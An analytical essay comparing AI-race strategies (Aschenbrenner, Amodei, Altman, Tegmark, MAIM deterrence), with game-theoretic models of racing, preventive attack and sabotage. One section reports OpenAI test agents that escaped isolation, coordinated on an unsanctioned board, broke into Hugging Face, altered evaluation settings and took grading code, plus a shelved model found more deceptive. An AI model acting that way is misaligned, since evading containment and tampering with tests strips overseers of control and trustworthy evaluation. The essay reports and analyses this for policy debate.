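Leopold Aschenbrenner is not a lab leader, but he describes the use of force that Altman leaves out. OpenAI fired him before he published *Situational Awareness*, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. His geopolitical chapter is *The Free World Must Prevail*.

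Aschenbrenner imagines a billion or more automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working day and night on military technology. He thinks they could fit a century of progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and well-prepared defences, but the American-led coalition, which he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, won the ground war in 100 hours. He gives the coalition's losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

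The comparison fits Aschenbrenner's numbers fairly well, and much better than Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen fits Amodei's. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of weapons development. A lead of six months is worth only about five years, which would hardly make an enemy helpless. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could be enough therefore depends on recursive self-improvement. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a few months could separate systems of roughly human ability from systems far above it. The first superintelligences might then disable an enemy's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with small drones, even before their owner had time to rebuild its own army. He calls this only "plausible", but he thinks a lead of a couple of years would probably let its holder destroy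 even a rival's nuclear deterrent.

The Gulf War also shows a weakness in his case. The coalition's advantage came from weapons it had already built and trained soldiers to use. A lead in AI research becomes a military lead only after a country has built and deployed the weapons that research makes possible. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that turn out enormous numbers of drones and missile interceptors, but building the robots and factories also takes time. He acknowledges that unknown "frictions" could slow things down.

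Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could lose its lead. Amodei relies mainly on chip controls to preserve it, but Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China might soon make enough adequate chips of its own. He also noted that China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. He thought America's best advantage was its algorithms, which might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But the labs' security was so poor that China could steal them, so he wanted the labs secured before anything else.

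### A margin for safety, and an offer to the loser

Aschenbrenner also wants a long lead because he worries about losing control of superintelligence. He thinks the leading country might need to pause for six months at the critical moment, or divert much of its compute to safety research. It could do so with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would probably race ahead for fear of China. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a secret programme could not have upset the balance.

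This plan is demanding by his own figures. A six-month pause would have used up most of America's lead in late 2026, even on the highest estimate of nine months.

Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win". The Americans would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, their rivals would accept safety rules and a ban on the spread of superintelligence, which presumably means giving up their own. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they will know they cannot win. He wants to make the offer partly to keep them from attacking Western AI projects at the last minute.

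This bargain is coercive, even though it contains no explicit threat. The rival accepts because it would otherwise face an overwhelmingly stronger opponent, and the United States would use its power to enforce the rules afterwards. Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology and agreed not to build bombs. But the Soviet Union and China kept their nuclear weapons under that arrangement. It mostly restrained weaker states, so it is weak evidence that a great power would give up the decisive weapon of its time.

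The timing is difficult too. If the Americans make the offer early, China may still believe it can catch up. If they wait until their victory is certain, China would have to trust their promise of non-interference with no way to punish them for breaking it. Aschenbrenner recognises in a footnote that there would be a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before its lead became irreversible. His offer would have to persuade China within that same period.

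Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have not closely matched events. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that export controls had loosened.

### How the three versions differ

| | Amodei | Altman and OpenAI | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead needed | A clear advantage, "even just a temporary one"; later, a buffer of a few years | A lead of unstated size | About two years for safety; months might be decisive if AI improves itself very quickly |
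| Role of force | Military superiority is the stick | None in the op-ed; in 2025, custom models for national security but no coercion of other states | Overwhelming superiority makes rivals accept the deal and enforces it |
| Offer to China | AI's benefits if it stops competing; from 2026, it must also give up AI-powered repression | Dialogue in 2024, exclusion from American AI in 2025, shared safety standards in 2026 | Non-interference and peaceful benefits, in return for accepting limits on superintelligence |
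| Who governs | A coalition of sovereign democracies, with no stated way of making decisions | An American-led coalition, alongside international bodies that include China | The United States, with its allies behind it |

A Chinese leader who cared most about staying in power would probably prefer Aschenbrenner's terms to Amodei's, if he could trust them. Aschenbrenner promises to leave the Communist Party alone at home. In 2024 Amodei already wanted free information to weaken autocracies, and by 2026 he also wanted intelligence services to undermine them from within.

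Altman's version requires the least from China, and it does not depend on superintelligence transforming war. The United States could build data centres, sell AI to its partners and negotiate safety standards even if the military balance hardly changed. But Altman's plan offers no guidance on how the coalition should use the kind of power Aschenbrenner expects AI to give it.

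## The objection that racing makes loss of control more likely

Amodei's, Altman's and Aschenbrenner's plans all depend on the coalition controlling the AI it builds. A superintelligence that its American developers could not control would be no help against China, however early it arrived. Max Tegmark based his reply to Amodei, *The Hopium Wars*, on this point, and published it in the same month as *Machines of Loving Grace*.

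Tegmark argues that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will cut corners on safety to try to win. He defines AGI as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, and he thinks people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He concludes that the winner would build something it could not control and would lose along with everyone else. In Amodei's description of the coalition, Tegmark objects most to the phrase "scaling quickly", which he takes to mean racing to build AGI.

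### An arms race and a suicide race

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one crosses the finish line. He gives no figures, so the tables below use invented ones to illustrate the difference. Each country either races to build AGI or holds back. The first number in each cell is the result for the United States and the second is for China. Higher is better, and 0 is a catastrophe.

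An arms race might look like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

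A suicide race looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| US races | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Here neither country can gain anything by racing. The first and second tables differ only in their assumption about whether the country that builds AGI can control it. The two governments can be just as hostile in both tables, and AGI can be just as useful in war.

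Most people's beliefs lie somewhere between the two. Suppose that whoever builds AGI has a 50% chance of controlling it, which halves every number in the first table except the 3s for mutual restraint. A country that races alone then gets 2 on average, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. But if its rival is already racing, it gets 1 by joining in and only 0.5 by holding back. Each country should therefore hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and race otherwise. With these numbers, once the chance of control exceeds 75%, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does.

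Tegmark's conclusion that "the only winning move is not to play" therefore holds only in the extreme case where control is hopeless. In the intermediate cases, a country that holds back alone does worse than one that races. A commenter under *The Hopium Wars* similarly argued that the winning move is an agreement. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who considers the two equally bad would score coming second as 0 instead of 1, and would have more to gain from racing whenever China's restraint was in doubt.

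Tegmark thinks the chance of controlling AGI is very low if companies keep scaling quickly. His group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017. He argues that most alignment work trains language models not to say bad things, rather than not to have bad goals. Researchers cannot yet measure a language model's goals, or even define them properly. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and says research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He added that a company with a plan would have no reason to keep it secret, because even the loser of the race is better off if the winner's AGI is under control. This is a good argument that nobody had a proven method in 2024, but weaker evidence that nobody would find one in time.

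### Tool AI instead of AGI

Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI" at full speed and hold back AGI until its developers can show that they control it. Tool AI is AI that people can control and use to accomplish specific goals. He believes it can deliver almost everything people now want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads, better energy technology and personal tutoring. He thinks AGI will be worth the wait if it takes another couple of decades.

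National safety standards would separate the two. The United States already requires drug companies to measure benefits and side effects before they sell a drug. It also requires jet engines to have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour and nuclear reactors to have a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. Tegmark wants a similar numerical guarantee for AGI. The rules would cover development as well as sale, like those for biological research that could start a pandemic. Companies would still have a strong incentive to solve the control problem, since solving it could make them large profits.

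He does not think this requires a treaty at first. Countries regulate medicines and aircraft to protect their own people, and he expects the United States and China to regulate AI for the same reason. They could later harmonise their standards and press other countries to adopt them, a result he calls a "detente".

National self-interest is enough only if both governments believe their situation resembles the second table. A government that gave its own developers a 90% chance of keeping control would see the situation as an arms race and would be tempted to exempt its military projects. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a system is tool AI, because a developer may sincerely believe that it controls the system until the system does something unexpected.

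### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept two assumptions that they attribute to supporters of a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They try to show that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, without estimating how likely loss of control is. The next section covers one of the dangers, that a rival might attack before it falls too far behind.

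Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. They add that the military advantage would be decisive only if AI's abilities grew extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But they also expect the risk of losing control to be highest when growth is very fast. Competition makes this worse by pushing each state to finish before its safeguards are ready.

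This argument applies most directly to Aschenbrenner, who relies on a sudden jump in AI ability to explain how a lead of months could be decisive. In 2024 Amodei expected experiments and hardware to slow recursive self-improvement, so he could have replied that the coalition would gain its superiority gradually, but he would then have had to explain why China could not keep pace. By January 2026 he was writing of a "runaway advantage", so the argument applied to him too.

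Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to race. The 50% case above has the same structure. Katzke and Futerman propose verification as the solution. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and states have managed to verify past agreements under these conditions. Their expectation looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also gives reason to hope for restraint. It uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

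### How a lead affects caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled corner-cutting in a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and being careful slows a team down. The model has four main quantities:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety (s) is how careful a team chooses to be, from 0 to 1. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s.
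- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing to another team, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe.
- The lead (Δ) is the difference in capability between the best team and the second best.

The team with the highest capability minus safety level (c − s) wins. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader in equilibrium chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ/e), or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

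The formula comes from comparing the follower's two options. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it would then win with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's safe victory. Overtaking is better only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without the follower cutting its own safety to overtake is therefore Δ/e.

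| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (Δ/e) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (small) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 (large) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 (large) | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The first two rows support Amodei, since a larger lead makes the leader much more careful. The third supports his critics, because with the same large lead, the chance of catastrophe triples if the teams come to see losing as no better than catastrophe. It is the follower's enmity that limits the leader's caution, because the follower decides whether to cut corners. If the coalition's pursuit of military superiority makes China dread an American victory more, the coalition could lose some or all of the caution it gains from its lead.

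Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger rises on average as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams that know the race is close have the strongest reason to reduce safety precautions. A lead of 0.1 or 0.4 in the model cannot be converted into months. The model's teams choose a level of safety only once, so they cannot learn from accidents or negotiate.

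### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered this kind of objection in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He agreed that a race was dangerous. He said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would have good economic and military reasons to keep racing, and almost nothing would stop them.

Amodei's solution was for the United States to build a lead large enough to leave time for safety work. With a two-year lead, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. It could gain that lead by speeding up or by holding China back. He preferred to hold China back with export controls, which he thought could widen the gap without leaving American companies less time for caution. He acknowledged that the plan "may be futile".

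This answer to Tegmark has some merit, because he treats fast scaling as the essence of the entente strategy, whereas Amodei wants much of the lead to come from slowing the other side. But for the plan to work, the United States must know roughly how large its lead is, or it cannot tell how much time it can spare. Its companies must use that time for safety rather than for building better products, and they must be able to recognise when a system is too dangerous to develop further.

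The lead must also be large. In May 2026 Anthropic thought that the United States and its allies might still secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted quickly against smuggling and distillation. It added that such a lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

Amodei also told ChinaTalk that stronger evidence of danger could change his mind about slowing down. The existing arguments for extreme danger worried him, but he thought they were nowhere near strong enough to persuade two competing superpowers to pause. He told people who wanted to stop, "Your number one task should be to develop that evidence." Some evidence of this kind came from OpenAI's agents about a year and a half later.

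### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test more than to steal the answers.

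OpenAI's own systems were also affected. The company said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, in an account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that November in *AI #195*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

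These events support Tegmark's premise that developers do not reliably control the systems they build. OpenAI was ahead of every Chinese lab at the time, but its lead did not prevent the break-in. The events also cast doubt on the idea that a leader can tell when to stop, because developers rely on tests to decide and the agents tampered with one. However, they do not prove that competition caused the break-in, since a company with no rivals might also have isolated its agents badly. The break-in was also not the irreversible disaster of a suicide race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, although he feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

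OpenAI's next decision is better evidence for Amodei's side. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. So a company in a close commercial race detected a problem and gave up a release because of it. OpenAI gave up little, however, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent accidents like the one in July, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents.

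### Whether the companies will slow down

By the end of July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

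The letter supports the objection that racing discourages caution, and it comes from people who experience the pressure directly. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei went further in September. Puel (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still regarded slowing down as fundamentally impossible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind because recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up AI development and because the OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He had not supported a pause in 2023, he explained, because the models of that time were so limited that studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models offered far more to learn from.

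He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
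3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Puel called this the first time a lab had promised to act alone, but considered the measures modest. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined Musk and Altman in endorsing the essay within nine hours. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

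Some commitments followed. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Evaluators and auditors make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it is being careful, but they do not by themselves slow it down.

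The companies still have incentives to move quickly. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei says Anthropic promotes a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because those practices attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's approach causes others to copy its safety practices but also to race to superintelligence, which is Tegmark's argument about countries applied to companies. He added that those safety practices are still far from adequate.

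Competition between American companies is a serious problem for Amodei's plan. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader's caution depends on its lead over the nearest rival, and an American lab's nearest rival is usually another American lab. A two-year lead over China would do little to help Anthropic slow down if OpenAI were two weeks behind. Amodei's answer, a law binding all the companies, could work, but in November 2026 he was still outlining what such a law should contain.

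### How much time the lead allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. The highest estimate of that lead in late 2026 was nine months, so by his own reasoning it could not provide the time he wanted. He would have to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down too.

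Parrack argues that an American company could slow down for safety and then regain its lead. In his view, America's main advantage over China is its compute, which he puts at nine to one, and its lead of a few months in research matters less. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. If so, a company could use six months of its lead for safety work and recover them in about seven months at full speed. Even if the two countries' models remained equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack adds that a steady pace may not slow progress much overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

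This is the best available defence of the idea that a company can use its lead to improve safety, because it can use a fixed number of months only once, while extra compute lets it rebuild its lead. The defence depends on security and on chip controls continuing to work, which a later section examines. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models, copy the research secrets behind them or distil the models' abilities. He says the labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state, and wants them to use the slower pace to improve their security.

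Amodei also assumes that the leading country will be the careful one. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his warning that Chinese projects will run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". Yet the incidents that convinced Amodei to slow down happened at American companies, including a less severe one at Anthropic. Amodei considers both that China might lose control of its AI and that it might keep control and dominate the democracies, so Bauschard is not quite fair to accuse him of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that states will keep control of it. The harder case for him is Tegmark's worry that an American company will stay ahead and lose control of its own AI.

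An agreement with China could provide more time than any lead, but the lead may make an agreement harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual deal. If both countries slowed down equally, the gap would remain. The more firmly the coalition insists on keeping that gap, the less reason China has to agree to the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

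## The objection that a bid for superiority invites sabotage

A coalition could bid for military superiority without the Chinese consent that an agreement on pacing requires, but China would still decide how to respond. It might launch a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The attack could start short of war, with China hacking the coalition's data centres or secretly sabotaging its equipment. Katzke and Futerman count this among the dangers of a race to superintelligence. The coalition would be most exposed after announcing its aim and before gaining the superiority to protect itself.

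### Why a weakening state may strike first

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two states should usually do better by agreeing on a division that reflects who would probably win. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon identified a commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to do so. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong, nobody can make it keep the promise. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In 2006 Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power create the same problem in several kinds of conflict that scholars had explained separately.

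A simple model shows when attacking makes sense. Two states compete for a prize worth 1 in every period, such as control over a territory. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize forever. Four numbers describe the position of the weakening state:

- p is its chance of winning a war today.
- f is how far it expects that chance to fall by the next period.
- c is what a war would cost it.
- d is the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next period.

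A prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1−d) in total, so attacking now is worth p/(1−d) − c.

If the state waits, its rival can offer at most the entire prize for one period, worth 1, to keep the peace. After that, the rival is stronger and will offer only what the state could get by fighting at that point, (p−f)/(1−d) − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d[(p−f)/(1−d) − c].

Attacking is better than waiting if

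d·f/(1−d) > 1 − p + c(1−d).

This is Fearon's condition in different symbols. The left side is the value of everything the state expects to lose through its decline. On the right, 1 − p is the most its rival can offer today beyond what the state could expect from fighting, and c(1−d) is what the state saves by postponing the cost of a war for one period.

If d is 0.9, p is 0.5 and c is 1, the whole prize is worth 10 and the loss from a war is a tenth of that.

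| Expected fall (f) | Loss from waiting, d·f/(1−d) | 1 − p + c(1−d) | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes |

The state would gain by attacking only if the fall exceeded about 0.067. The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. If the state lost the same 0.10 in ten steps of 0.01, it would not gain by attacking at any step, because its rival could compensate it along the way. Aschenbrenner, and Amodei in 2026, both expect recursive self-improvement to produce a sudden jump, and that is when the model predicts an attack.

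### Cheap sabotage and public declarations

The United States and China could each lose more in an open war than they could gain, so even a large decline in one country's relative power might not lead to war. Sabotage, by contrast, only has to delay the decline. If the victim cannot prove who was responsible, the saboteur also keeps the benefits of peace.

The model needs only a small change to include this. Suppose an act of sabotage has a probability q of succeeding, delays the fall by n periods and has an expected cost of s. It pays if

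q·f·(d + d² + … + dⁿ) > s.

With a fall of 0.05, a 50% chance of success and a delay of two periods, the left side is about 0.043. The fall is too small to justify a war with a cost of 1, but it justifies sabotage with a cost below about 0.043. If the only cost of sabotage is the risk that exposure leads to such a war, the state would accept a risk of up to about 4%.

RAND's Karl Mueller makes a similar point in one of the five essays in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Defences normally deter an attacker by making failure likely, but he notes that this works poorly if an attack requires so little that even a tiny chance of success makes it worthwhile. Threats of retaliation also deter less if the attacker expects to stay hidden. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

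A public declaration of intent can change the result because f is the fall Chinese leaders expect in their chance of winning. Suppose they see a 50% chance that the United States will gain an advantage that cuts their chance of winning by 0.10. The expected fall is 0.05, and they do not attack. If American statements persuade them that the chance is 80%, the expected fall rises to 0.08, and attacking becomes worthwhile even though no one has built any more data centres.

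Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" is a declaration of this kind, and Situational Awareness says more bluntly that "the United States must win". Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war if its rival already feels insecure. He doubts that Washington could control the message, because companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

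Essays by company leaders are not government policy, however, and Chinese intelligence would notice American data centres without them. Silence might even make matters worse. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Her argument supports openness about what AI can do, but not announcing a plan to use it to dominate a rival.

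### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They claimed that the threat of sabotage already deters any state from trying to dominate the world through AI. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a name modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which neither side can attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

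In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney break the argument into four steps. Superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other state, including nuclear powers. China would rather risk war than be at America's mercy. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China. Both countries therefore settle for slower development and a balance of power.

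Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions that a worried state could take:

1. It spies on its rival's AI projects.
2. It secretly interferes with the training of new models.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on data centres.
4. It strikes data centres physically.
5. It threatens targets unrelated to AI or widens the conflict.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make escalation predictable by agreeing on which AI projects are intolerable and finding ways to verify what the other side is doing. It also suggests building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is deterrence through the threat of sabotage, is one of three parts of the strategy. The other two are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and remaining competitive in AI and its supply chains.

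In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote Amodei's remark that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage as evidence that the leading companies plan to let AI do AI research by itself. They argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that sabotaging such a project would be self-defence. If they are right, Amodei's plan fails when the coalition tries to turn its lead into military superiority, because China would sabotage the leading projects before they were finished.

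The same evidence weakens the claim that sabotage already deters anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier companies are planning for fully autonomous AI research, which is the step Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees no sign that either government thinks about the race in these terms, and a threat cannot influence the other side's plans if that side has not noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that no company has yet begun fully autonomous AI research and that governments will become more alert as AI advances. But MAIM would then be a forecast rather than an account of how states behave now.

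### What critics doubt, and how Hendrycks and Khoja reply

To sabotage a dangerous project in time, a state has to know that it exists. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres reveal only part of a country's progress. Better algorithms are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior officials and many American developers. A breakthrough might also happen faster than spies can report it. Research is spread across many sites as well, and at least a dozen labs are building frontier models in the United States alone.

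Arnold considers two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might overlook a new model design and find out too late that China has won. Each side also knows that the other could make the first mistake, which gives both a reason to strike early. Closer spying would not easily fix this, because an agent who can monitor a lab's progress can also steal its research.

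Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but blame the race itself. They argue that poor information would make any competition for superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to permit inspections. They are right that the danger does not come from their theory. But they rely partly on verification methods that states have not yet put in place, so their argument is more convincing as a reason to build those methods than as evidence that the situation is stable now.

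Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states could agree on when to act, because AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, whereas a nuclear missile in flight is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people. They think superintelligence would then take months or years, leaving time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

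Their red line is less clear than it sounds. AI already does most of the programming at Anthropic, and companies could hand the rest of their research to AI one task at a time. If the final stage is slow, a rival will struggle to tell when the line was crossed. A fast final stage would give the rival its strongest reason to attack and the least time to check the evidence.

Sabotage might also do too little damage. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a data centre, train its models elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, that most labs have lax security, and that powerful states could block the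 supply of the best hardware for months or years. They add that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, since protecting the project would use up money and effort that could have gone into research.

That last reply is persuasive when the lead is short. If the United States is at most nine months ahead, a nine-month interruption would erase its lead even if engineers later repaired everything. But China would have to avoid losing as much time to American retaliation.

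Escalation is the hardest problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be more provocative still. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The threat of retaliation would then deter the saboteur instead of the country racing to superintelligence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in an earlier essay of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear deterrence held when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

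Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. In their scheme, sabotage works by disabling a rival's project, so it can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. But they also want early acts of sabotage to warn the rival that it has gone too far. A state that hides its involvement well enough to escape retaliation may not deliver that warning, because the victim could mistake the sabotage for an accident.

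### Better security may leave only missiles

Aschenbrenner and Parrack want American labs to protect themselves against Chinese spies and hackers. This would help preserve the lead, but it could also deny China the less violent ways to limit its losses. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing an AI model is a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. In the model above, theft reduces f without destroying anything. If China could copy the best American models, it would have little reason to bomb the data centres that trained them.

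*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence under MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. It also argues that deterrence is unlikely to stop AI progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while.

Mueller is more favourable to protection. Most measures that help an AI industry survive an attack, such as spare capacity, add little offensive power and so do not threaten anyone. He also wants better methods of tracing attacks, which would make deniable sabotage riskier. His main reservation is the cost, because companies and governments must pay for protection in advance and an attacker can still target whichever weak point remains.

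Both arguments can be right. Good defences make sabotage less likely to succeed, but they don't reduce what China expects to lose by waiting. The coalition is safest if it also gives China some reason to believe that the outcome will be tolerable.

### China, Iraq and Iran

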